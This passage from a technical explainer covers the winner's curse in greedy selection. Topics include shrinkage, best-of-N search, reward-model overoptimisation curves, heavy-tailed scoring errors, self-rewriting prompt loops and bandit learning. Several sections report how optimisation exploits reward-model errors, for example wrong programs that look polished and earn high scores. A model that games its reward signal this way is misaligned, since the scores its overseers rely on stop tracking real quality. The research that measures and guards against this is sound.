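This calculation is called shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean. With m = 0 and τ = σ, w is one half, so an estimate of 2 becomes 1. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing by the shrunken values, which removes the winner's curse on average if the prior is right. But when every option has the same prior and the same amount of independent noise, w is the same for all of them, so shrinkage doesn't change their order and the highest raw estimate is still the best pick. The agent should expect its choice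 to be worth less than the raw estimate, but no other use of the same scores would choose better on average.

Correcting the overestimate can make the choice worse. A common method splits the data, using one half to choose the winner and the other to estimate its value. The second estimate played no part in the choice, so the winner's curse doesn't affect it. But the choice now depends on only half the data, which multiplies the noise in the estimates used to make it by √2. For two options with D = σ, the chance of choosing the worse one rises from 24 to 31 per cent. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, choosing by the uncorrected estimates gave the lowest regret whenever the options differed, including in a simulation calibrated to real website experiments. Data splitting and related methods were useful for predicting how well the winner would do.

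The case for trusting the highest score fails if some options have noisier scores than others, because the shrinkage weight w then differs between them and shrinkage can change their order. It also fails if the model has a bias that favours particular options. Heavy-tailed noise, where very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, can also make it fail, because an extreme score may then indicate a large error more than a good option.

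### One good action among nine uncertain ones

This example, an original calculation rather than a published result, shows how much unequal noise can affect which action is chosen. A robot can take ten actions. One is truly worth 1, and trainers have scored it so often that its estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The other nine are worth 0, but each has been scored only once, with a standard deviation of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the good action's estimate as exactly 1.

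The greedy robot chooses correctly only if all nine uncertain estimates are below 1. Each is below 1 with probability Φ(1) = 0.841, so the chance of an error is

1 − 0.841⁹ = 1 − 0.211 = 0.789

The robot takes a worthless action about 79 per cent of the time. Its highest estimate averages about 1.55, while the action it takes is worth 0.21 on average.

Greedy selection would do better here if the robot had less feedback on the good action. If that action also had only one score, with a standard deviation of 1, the robot would choose wrongly about 66 per cent of the time. An error would sometimes raise the good action's score above the other actions' scores, which can't happen when its score is nearly exact. The extra feedback helps only if the robot accounts for how uncertain each estimate is.

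More feedback on the uncertain actions solves the problem. With sixteen independent scores for each, their averages have a standard deviation of 1/√16 = 0.25, and a worthless action must be overrated by four standard deviations to win. The chance of an error falls to

1 − Φ(4)⁹ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 per cent. Including the good action's own small noise raises this to about 0.09 per cent.

Shrinkage helps without any new feedback. Take a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. For an uncertain action, w = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so its estimate is halved. For the good action, w = 1/(1 + 0.01) = 0.99, so its estimate barely moves. An uncertain action now needs a raw estimate above 2 to win, and the chance of an error is

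1 − Φ(2)⁹ = 1 − 0.977⁹ ≈ 0.19

The robot errs about 21 per cent of the time once we allow for the slight shrinkage and noise in the good action's estimate.

The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior variance of 4, the robot would shrink the uncertain estimates by only a fifth and still err about 63 per cent of the time. With a variance of 0.25, it would almost never err. The smaller variance suits this example better, because the ten true values lie close together. A designer who doesn't know the true values can't choose the variance this way, and Ben-Haim argues that the problem with the Bayesian remedy is where the prior probabilities come from. Berman and colleagues test a method that estimates the prior variance from the scores, by subtracting the noise variance from the variance observed between options. With few options this estimate is rough, and it can shrink the score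 of a truly outstanding option too much. Another approach is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score.

### A small change in the scores can switch the action

A small error in the scores can change the highest score only slightly, but it can switch the choice to a different action. If no score changes by more than 0.002, the highest score can't change by more than 0.002 either. Now suppose the corridor robot predicts 0.301 for waiting and 0.300 for stepping forward. Raising the prediction for stepping forward to 0.302 makes the robot step forward every time it is in that state, where before it always waited. In mathematical terms, the maximum is a continuous function of the scores, while the action that attains it changes discontinuously at a tie.

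Switching between two actions has little effect on the true reward when they are about equally good, but it can have a large effect when their scores are close and their true rewards are far apart, which can happen if one of the scores contains a large error. Two reward models with nearly identical scores can then produce robots that perform very differently. An agent that chooses at random, with probabilities that rise smoothly with the scores, would behave only slightly differently under the two models.

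Ties also make it harder to measure how uncertain the result is. A common method, the bootstrap, recomputes an estimate on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. Berman and colleagues explain that the standard version fails for the maximum when two options are exactly equal, even with very large samples. Modified versions work in theory, but with small samples their results depend heavily on settings the user must choose.

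### A model can be accurate on past data and still mislead

Greedy selection can go wrong even without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with unlimited, noise-free data. A decision-maker chooses a setting t between 0 and 1. The outcome rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to a peak at t₀, then falls linearly back to 0 at t = 1. The data cover all settings evenly, but the decision-maker fits a straight line through the origin, which can't represent the fall.

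With a peak of 10 at t₀ = 0.99, the best-fitting line has a slope of (1 + 0.99) × 10/2 = 9.95. It is almost right over 99 per cent of the range, and its typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.6. Since the line always rises, its highest prediction is 9.95 at t = 1, where the true outcome is 0. Moving the peak to 0.999 reduces the typical error to about 0.2 but slightly increases the error at the chosen setting. A model can therefore be accurate on average and still have a large error at the setting it selects, because the choice depends on a small region that hardly affects the average.

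Bastani and colleagues call this a winner's curse, although the error here is bias in the sense defined earlier. New data wouldn't help, nor would splitting the data, since both halves would produce the same line. A reward model that learned from ordinary behaviour could fail in the same way. If trainers approve of a robot pressing a button more firmly, but have rarely seen it press hard enough to break the button, a simple model may give the hardest press the highest score.

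A more flexible model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In another example, an agency has sent nearly all refugees to location B and very few to location A. A refugee's prospects depend on one personal characteristic, such as education, and are the same in both places. The data can't show whether that characteristic helps everywhere or only in B. Such models usually include a penalty on large coefficients to keep them stable, and here the penalty splits the effect equally between the two explanations. The model's predictions for B are right, but it predicts only half the effect in A. It therefore recommends A for people with below-average values of the characteristic and B for everyone else, and predicts an overall gain of about 0.2 times the size of the true effect, when the real gain is zero. This error occurs even though the model can represent the true pattern, is accurate on past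 data, and gives nearly the same answer each time it is refitted.

To test this under more realistic conditions, Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in 43 locations. Each person's chance of finding a job was the average of a personal effect and a location effect, so when every location was full, rearranging people could not change the expected number of jobs. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used the models to place another 1,000, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. Boosted decision trees, the method in an influential earlier study, still predicted about 60 per cent more employment. Two other kinds of model predicted smaller gains. Published estimates of the gain for real refugee placement range from 22 to 75 per cent.

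The simulation tests only for inflated estimates, because all placements are equally good by design and a mistaken choice does no harm. In the straight-line example, by contrast, the agent chooses one of the two worst settings. Bastani and colleagues also say their result doesn't prove that the real placement methods are ineffective. After they shared their criticism, the researchers behind one of those methods produced new estimates that don't rely on a model's predictions. But the problem is widespread. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from decisions based on data, 53 relied on a model's own predictions to calculate the gain, and 35 of those used the same model that had made the decisions.

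### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Greedy selection can compound its errors when each choice becomes the starting point for the next. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions, scores the new versions on a small set of test questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. The scores count correct answers and involve no human judgement. They are noisy because there are few questions, but the selection rule is the same one a greedy agent applies to a reward model.

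Their formula extends the winner's curse to candidates that differ in quality. If the true effects of K rewrites have standard deviation s, and each measured effect has its own noise with standard deviation e, then on fresh questions

overestimate of the winner = κ(K) × e² / √(s² + e²)

winner's true lead over the average rewrite = κ(K) × s² / √(s² + e²)

When s = 0, the options are equally good and the overestimate is κ(K) × e. For four rewrites with s = 4 points and e = 8 points, the winner appears to lead the average rewrite by 9.2 points, of which 1.8 are real and 7.4 are error. Using sixteen times as many questions would reduce e to 2 points, which would raise the real lead to 3.7 points and lower the overestimate to 0.9.

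A lead over the other rewrites doesn't make the winner better than the current instruction. When Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 separate questions, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 per cent of later rewrites did. The current version and its challengers therefore don't deserve the same prior. If rewrites change accuracy by μ points on average and the noise is independent, the rule that maximises the expected gain in one round accepts a rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds

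−μ × e² / s²

For μ = −4, s = 4 and e = 8, the best threshold is a gain of 16 points. A greedy loop accepts any gain above zero, which is the best threshold only if rewrites neither help nor harm on average.

Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered experiment, with their hypotheses fixed in writing beforehand. They tested two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each round produced four rewrites of the instruction, and every round used the same test questions. With 16 test questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on the 600 separate questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the measured gain was 12.5 points, but real accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it began, a difference small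 enough to be chance.

Adding questions had a less consistent effect on the choices. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 questions raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, it made no clear difference. Rules stricter than greedy acceptance didn't produce the improvement their design would suggest. A threshold based on the Bayesian calculation ended 2.1 points below greedy selection on average, and a rule that confirmed each winner on a second half of the questions ended 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant.

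One possible reason is that reusing the questions changes later comparisons. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and a new rewrite has to beat that score to replace it. This makes greedy selection more cautious, though it may also keep a lucky instruction too long. The data fit this explanation, since later replacements overstated their gains less than the formula predicts for fresh questions. But Hu and Tang didn't isolate the cause.

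They found the same separation between score and choice in GEPA, a published program that improves instructions by having a language model reflect on its failures. These are its average gains over the starting program, in percentage points, when it selected on 16 questions:

| Task | Gain according to the selection score | Gain on 600 separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
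| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

Selecting on 256 questions brought the two columns to within 3 points of each other but didn't detectably increase the real gains. Because GEPA's test set was small, it could try far more instructions with the same compute, which may have made up for the noisier choices.

A few fresh questions were much more useful for measuring progress than a stricter acceptance rule. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of their 16-question loops on 64 questions they had not used for selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and distinguishing improvements of a few points would take several hundred questions.

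## When does searching more candidates make the result worse?

Best-of-N is greedy selection with an adjustable strength. Each extra candidate gives the system another chance to find a better answer, but it also strengthens the winner's curse. If every score contains the same amount of independent, normally distributed noise, the winner's true reward still rises on average as N grows. It can fall on average only if the noise violates one of these conditions.

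### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of answers changes as a system searches harder for high scores. Paying people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. A language model then wrote answers, one of the smaller reward models guided the selection, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

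The labels contained no random errors, because the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the better one. Any decline in the gold score therefore came from the small models' failure to reproduce the gold model's scores.

To compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning, they measured how far each had moved the language model from its starting point. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

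KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 0.6 for N = 4, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β, which depend on the reward model, describe the initial gain and the later damage. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, but the fall takes many candidates. A curve that peaks at d = 2, or about 150 candidates, has lost a third of its peak gain by N = 60,000 and reaches zero only at about 24 million. The best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results of a later experiment that went up to 60,000.

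Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores and less damage from over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence raised the score the small model gave at a given distance but not the gold score, so its effect was similar to stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

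Researchers took these curves as a measurement of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues argued that ordinary noise couldn't explain the falls. If the true reward and the noise are normal and independent, the expected true reward rises linearly with the score, with slope w, the shrinkage weight, which is positive however large the noise is. They therefore attributed the falls mainly to answers unlike the training data, such as very long ones, for which a pattern the reward model had learned no longer held. That would be bias in the sense used here, but the experiments didn't test this explanation directly. They also didn't cover label errors, since the gold model's score was correct by definition.

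### Why only the top of the ranking matters

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formula that holds whatever causes the errors. Among a very large number of answers to one prompt, an answer's quantile u is the share that score below it, so the answer at u = 0.99 outscores 99 per cent of the others. Q(u) is the average true reward of answers at quantile u.

A randomly drawn answer is equally likely to fall at any quantile. All N candidates fall below u with probability u^N, so the winner's quantile has the density N × u^(N−1), the derivative of u^N. Averaging Q with these weights gives the expected true reward of best-of-N:

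V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du

The weights move towards the top of the ranking as N grows. The winner comes from the top 1 per cent with probability 1 − 0.99^N:

| Candidates (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | 92% |

Suppose answers in the lower half of the reward model's ranking are correct 30 per cent of the time, the next 49 per cent are correct 70 per cent of the time, and the top 1 per cent are correct 20 per cent of the time. A random answer is correct 49.5 per cent of the time. Best-of-N reaches its highest accuracy, 66 per cent, at N = 6. Its accuracy falls to 46 per cent at N = 64 and 24 per cent at N = 256. A test of the reward model on random pairs of answers could easily miss the problem, since only about 2 per cent of pairs would include an answer from the top 1 per cent.

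Adding one more candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and the gain or loss is then the change in Q between their two quantiles. The probability that the winner's quantile moves from below u to above it is u^N × (1 − u), which is largest at u = N/(N + 1). The effect of going from 99 candidates to 100 therefore depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling near the 99th percentile.

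If Q never falls, extra candidates never make the result worse on average. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) also has a single peak, and the designer can stop adding candidates when the next one brings no expected gain. Gui and colleagues credit the basic formula to earlier work, but they add an explanation of when Q starts to fall and a way to check for it.

### How the shape of the errors decides the outcome

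To see why Q might turn down, suppose that half of all answers are correct, with a true reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The score is the true reward plus an error. An answer that scores s is either correct with an error of s − 1, or wrong with an error of s. If p(x) is the probability density of an error of size x, the odds that the answer is correct are

p(s − 1) / p(s)

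The table, an original calculation from this formula, gives the chance that an answer with a given score is correct. The last column gives the accuracy that best-of-N approaches as N grows without limit.

| Error | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 6 | Score 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
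| Heavy-tailed (Student t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 75% | 71% | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 if correct and 2 if wrong | 67% | 14% | 0.07% | almost 0 | 0% |

When the error is normally distributed, each additional point of error is harder to get than the last. A higher score is therefore less likely to come from a wrong answer that got lucky, so more candidates always help. In this example, best-of-64 is correct 92 per cent of the time. Further gains come slowly because the largest of N normal errors grows only in proportion to √(ln N).

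The tails of a Laplace distribution shrink by the same factor with every point, here about 2.7. A correct answer needs one point less error than a wrong one to reach the same high score, so any answer scoring above 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be correct as wrong, however high the score. Best-of-N accuracy therefore levels off at 73 per cent and is effectively there by N = 64.

With heavy-tailed error, the probability of a larger error falls more slowly than by any such constant factor. An error of 100 is then almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 gives little information about whether the answer is correct. Best-of-N still improves at first, because moderately high scores are informative. In this example it peaks at about 72 per cent with 11 candidates, then falls to 66 per cent at N = 100 and 54 per cent at N = 10,000, approaching the 50 per cent of random choice as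 N grows. Gui and colleagues calculate that the peak comes at N = 5 for a heavier tail (1 degree of freedom) and at 22 to 24 for a lighter one (5 degrees of freedom). Tripling the size of the noise mainly lowers these peaks and barely changes the N at which they occur.

The last row has no heavy tails, but wrong answers have noisier scores than correct ones. A correct answer needs an error of three standard deviations to score 4, while a wrong one needs only two. The highest scores therefore come mostly from wrong answers, even though correct answers score higher on average. Best-of-N is right 59 per cent of the time at its peak, N = 3, but barely beats random choice at N = 8 and is right only 16 per cent of the time at N = 64. Unequal noise can make searching many candidates much worse than choosing at random, whereas heavy-tailed error that is independent of quality only brings the result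 back to the level of random choice.

Gui and colleagues prove the same results for any true reward with a fixed minimum and maximum. As the number of candidates grows, the true reward of the selected answer approaches the maximum if the error is normal, approaches a level between the average and the maximum if it is Laplace, and returns to the average if it is heavy-tailed. If the error is normal but its size varies with the true reward, the selected answer's reward moves towards the level where the error is largest, which helps if the best answers have the noisiest scores.

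Even a very small share of heavy-tailed errors eventually reduces the result to random choice as the number of candidates, N, grows. Suppose a fault gives one answer in 10,000 a wild score. With 32 candidates, the fault can change the expected accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points, which few experiments would detect. With 10,000 candidates, the chance of including at least one such answer is 63 per cent. Testing up to some value of N therefore can't show that a larger N is safe.

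### Two related analyses

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had already found that the result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed. Its model of selection is slightly different: it accepts any answer whose score exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, independent of the true reward, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the accepted answers end up no better than average. If the error has very thin tails and is independent, and the true reward has no maximum, the average true reward of the accepted answers grows without limit.

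They also show that a KL penalty doesn't remove the problem when scores are heavy-tailed. A policy can raise its average score by about 1 if one in 1,000 of its answers scores above 1,000, or if one in a million scores above a million. With heavy tails, the original policy already produces such answers often enough that this change needs very little KL divergence, and the amount shrinks towards zero as the scores become more extreme. The policy's average score can therefore rise a lot while almost all its answers stay the same.

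Both analyses get their reassuring results by assuming that the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example without independence, in which the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. Scores are exact for very good and very bad answers, but have an error with standard deviation 2 for answers whose true reward is between −1 and 1. An extreme score then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large error. They say that the average true reward of the accepted answers tends to 0, although the calculation appears to give 1, the top of the mediocre range. Either way, searching more eventually stops helping, even though there are no heavy tails and the error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a dependence between error and quality also explains the declines Gao and colleagues saw, since the reward models that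 Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume no particular shape for the errors. They consider only the reward model's typical error ε, the square root of its average squared error on the language model's answers, and ask how bad best-of-N can be. In the worst cases they construct, its expected true reward falls short of the best policy's by at least

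0.95 × √(N × ε² / 32), or about 0.17 × ε × √N

Quadrupling N doubles this minimum loss, because a rare answer can have a large error without affecting the average much. Suppose the language model gives a particular bad answer 1 per cent of the time, and the reward model's only error is to overrate that answer by one point. The typical error is √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1, but 300 candidates will include the bad answer 95 per cent of the time.

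Searching too few candidates causes a different problem. The language model may not produce a good answer often enough for the search to find one, which researchers call poor coverage. If a good answer appears once in 200 attempts, 16 candidates include it about 8 per cent of the time and 300 include it 78 per cent of the time. The best N balances the chance of finding the good answer against the chance of finding an overrated one. Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic selection rule that avoids the decline at large N.

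In all three analyses, a reward model's average accuracy doesn't determine how many candidates are safe to search. The worst-case result needs few assumptions, but the loss it describes may not occur in practice. The results for particular tails describe what happens in the limit, if the errors have those tails. Only the quantile formula gives the result at a particular N without a model of the errors, but it requires measuring Q.

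### Simulations and mathematics problems

Gui and colleagues first simulated true rewards spread evenly around an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. They combined nine kinds of error with six levels of correlation between score and true reward, and drew 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination. In 24 of the 54 combinations, the true reward of the chosen candidate peaked and then clearly fell as the number of candidates, N, rose to 512. These were the four heaviest-tailed kinds of error at all six correlations. With normal error, the true reward kept improving, and Laplace error never produced a clear fall. With one mildly heavy-tailed error, it also kept improving up to N = 512, although the theory predicts an eventual return to the average.

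A higher correlation delayed the decline and made it smaller. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the loss by N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30. A separate simulation gave the worst answers the noisiest scores, and results clearly worsened at four of the six correlations. The largest loss, 1.94, made best-of-N worse than random choice. At one of those four correlations, the scores still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly. These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they don't show which kinds of error real reward models make.

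The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 problems from GSM8K, and four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, none of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a statistically supported fall in results as more candidates were searched.

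In one clear case, accuracy fell as the number of candidates (N) grew when the reward models received the MATH-500 answers without the questions. With Tulu-3 8B, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at N = 256 (95 per cent interval 3.2 to 8.8). The top 1 per cent of answers were 5.4 points more accurate than average when the model had the questions, but 3.1 points less accurate than average when it didn't.

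The unfamiliar input format, rather than the missing question, may have caused some or all of the fall. In the version that failed, the researchers sent the answer as if the user had written it. When they kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with the words "Question omitted", the fall almost disappeared. The experiment shows that best-of-N can fail on real answers when the reward model is used badly, but it provides little evidence that best-of-N fails in normal use.

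### Failures on public data

The broader test used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers per question from each of four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. PPE covers five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on each task, 65 combinations in all, and compared the accuracy of the four answers the reward model scored highest with the average accuracy of all 32.

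The top four were worse than average in 6 of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. Only one of the six, with Eurus-RM-7B, met the researchers' strict definition of a rise followed by a fall. Its accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at N = 32. In three others, selection clearly lowered accuracy from the start. Choosing from 32 programs was worse than picking one at random by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B.

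These six reward models ranked code poorly in general, not just at a few extreme scores. They put between 39 and 54 per cent of pairs of programs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The wrong programs with high scores tended to look polished. They were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs, and more of them ran without syntax errors and came with explanatory text. The result also depended on which model wrote the code. With Eurus-RM-7B, the top-scoring programs were 13 points more accurate than average when they came from Llama 3 8B, but 13 points less accurate when they came from Claude 3 Haiku.

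Starling-7B also shows why the distribution of scores is a poor warning sign. Kwa and colleagues had scored 16,000 passages of ordinary generated text with the same reward model and found a roughly normal distribution, with no sign of heavy tails. But light tails don't show whether the high scores belong to good answers, and the model's errors on code may differ from its errors on ordinary text.

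Failures are rare here, but that doesn't contradict the earlier overoptimisation curves. Gao and colleagues searched up to 60,000 candidates with reward models as small as 3 million parameters, while the public data stop at 32 candidates. A curve that peaks at 150 candidates would still be rising at 32.

### Choosing a cap on N

Gui and colleagues then tested whether a designer could decide when to search less by checking the accuracy of the top-scoring answers. For each combination of task and reward model, they split the questions in half. If the four highest-scoring answers in the first half were less accurate than average, they capped N at whichever of eight values, from 1 to 32, worked best on that half. Otherwise they kept N = 32. They measured the effect on the second half, then swapped the halves.

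The cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points across all 65 combinations (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 1.68). Nearly all of this came from the six failing combinations, which gained 9.2 points on average. Four of the six gains remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. A softened version of best-of-N, which chooses at random but favours high-ranked answers, gained almost as much, with 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the six.

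Measuring the top answers was not clearly better at predicting where a cap would help than counting how many pairs the reward model ordered correctly. The two measures scored 0.983 and 0.972, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference could be due to chance, and the data can hardly distinguish the measures because only 9 of the 130 tests showed a clear gain from the cap. The spread of the highest scores, which can be calculated without knowing which answers are correct, scored 0.355, worse than chance.

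Examining the top answers also helps the designer choose N, which a single accuracy figure can't do. But it requires a sample of answers from the same task and language model that have been checked for correctness. A program can check code by running it, but people would have to judge a letter of advice or a poem, and their judgements would be noisy too.

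## What goes wrong when a greedy agent is trained live by a person?

When an agent learns live, its choices also determine what its reward model learns next, because the trainer can score only what the agent does. Some of the model's errors therefore disappear quickly, while others can last throughout training. Best-of-N differs because it leaves the reward model unchanged, however many answers it compares.

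### Why underrated actions stay underrated

If the corridor robot overrates an action, it takes that action, and the trainer's disapproval lowers the estimate. But it chooses something else over an action it underrates, so it gets no score that would raise that estimate.

The simplest setting in which this happens is a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options that each give a reward of 1 or 0 with a fixed but unknown probability. A greedy agent tries every option once, then always takes the one with the highest average. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example of failure. If the best option gives 0 on its first try and another option gives 1, the agent never tries the best option again. The other option's average may fall, but it can't reach 0 because it includes that first 1. If the best option gives 1 with probability 0.8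 and the only other option does so with probability 0.5, this happens in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of runs. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) extends the argument to any number of options: if at least one gives 1 on its first try, the agent abandons all those that gave 0. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, earlier researchers proved that such failures remain fairly likely even when the agent starts with more samples of each option.

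A human trainer can give negative scores, so a greedy robot can come back to an abandoned action once the trainer's disapproval has pushed its current favourite low enough. The errors are still one-sided, as an original calculation shows. Suppose an action is truly worth 0, and each score for it is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The robot averages the scores and switches to an alternative, which has a settled estimate of 0, as soon as the average falls below 0. Half the time the very first score is −1 and the robot gives up at once. Otherwise it continues until the −1s outnumber the +1s, and a standard result on random walks guarantees that they eventually will. If this takes n scores, the final estimate is −1/n. Over all runs, the final estimate averages

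1 − π/2 ≈ −0.57

The individual scores average zero, but noise in them always leads the robot to underrate the action. Longer training doesn't correct this bias because the robot has stopped collecting scores for that action.

Knox and Stone rely on the trainer's punishments to make a greedy agent explore, which works well when the current action is bad. But suppose a mistaken keypress has left the robot's estimate for a quick step at −0.4, and the robot now takes slow steps, which it estimates at 0.6. Slow steps are acceptable, so an honest trainer approves of them and the robot doesn't go back to the quick step. To make it do so, the trainer would have to punish acceptable behaviour. If each update corrects a tenth of the error, it would take ten scores of −1 to push the estimate for the slow step below that for the quick one.

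Abandoning good options matters less when there are many of them. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that a greedy agent gets "free" exploration when it has many options. The agent drops some good options after unlucky rewards, but others remain, and in that paper's experiments it outperformed the leading alternatives. A robot with only three or five possible actions has less of this protection.

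### When generalisation helps and when it spreads the error

Unlike these bandit agents, a reward model usually shares what it learns between similar situations, which can correct an estimate that is too low. If one mistaken score stops the robot from stepping forward at one spot, it may still step forward a little further along the corridor, and the approval it earns there also raises the estimate at the first spot. Theory gives some support for this. The most notable positive results for greedy agents concern problems in which the situation changes from round to round and the reward is a weighted sum of the situation's features. As the situation changes, different actions can have the highest estimate, so the agent keeps learning about more than one of them.

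But sharing can also leave the agent with a wrong picture that its own feedback never contradicts. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) describes how early data can trap a greedy agent on a "decoy" option. To see how, suppose the robot's model can represent only two patterns of approval:

| Action | True pattern | False pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 1 |
| Slow step | 2 | 0 |
| Quick step | 3 | −1 |

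A few unlucky early scores for the two steps make the false pattern fit better than the true one. Under the false pattern, waiting is the best action, so the robot waits and the trainer gives it a 1. Both patterns predict this score, so more feedback on waiting can't show which is correct. The model predicts every new score correctly while the robot keeps taking the worst of the three actions. The paper's proof also covers random rewards, where the agent stays trapped if chance makes the early data resemble the false pattern and the decoy action's average score then stays close to its true value.

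### Forgetting on the TurtleBot

Sharing can also let a new lesson overwrite an old one. MacGlashan and colleagues saw this when they compared TAMER with COACH, their own method, which has no reward model and uses each score to change the policy directly. They trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to respond to a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. Every 33 milliseconds the robot chose to drive forward or backward, turn either way, or do nothing. The trainer, one of the researchers, sent scores of +1, +4 or −1 from a games controller.

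| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | Did TAMER learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Push-pull | Approach a distant ball, back away from a near one | Yes |
| Hide | Turn away from a distant ball, back away from a near one | Yes |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Yes |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between ball and cylinder | No |
| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | No |

COACH learned all five behaviours in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three that the trainer taught directly, but it tended to forget earlier decisions after learning a new one, so the trainer had to repeat the feedback for them. This forgetting ruined the "alternate" behaviour. The trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away, then to do the same with the cylinder. By then TAMER had forgotten part of the ball lesson, so the robot drifted off course when it should have returned to the ball.

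TAMER failed on cylinder navigation for a different reason. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a +4 to reinforce the whole journey. In COACH, a +4 also credited much earlier actions, with the credit halving about every four minutes back in time. TAMER credited only actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the score. MacGlashan and colleagues expected TAMER to fail here, and the result is little evidence about the effects of noise or greedy selection.

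To find out why TAMER forgot, the researchers built a simpler test. The robot should stay still whenever it could see the ball and move forward when it could see only the cylinder. The trainer first showed it the ball alone and pressed the reward key many times in quick succession when it stayed, which added up to a large score. Next, the trainer taught it to move forward with the cylinder alone. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for staying, it moved forward.

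Illustrative numbers make the reason clear. Suppose the model predicts 5 for staying and 2 for moving, and each update corrects 80 per cent of the error. A reward of 1 for staying is 4 points lower than the model predicted, so the new estimate is

5 + 0.8 × (1 − 5) = 1.8

The robot's estimate for staying is now less than 2, its estimate for moving, so it moves. The trainer approved of staying, but TAMER treats each score as a measurement of a fixed quantity, so a score of 1 lowers an estimate of 5. Under COACH, any positive score for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

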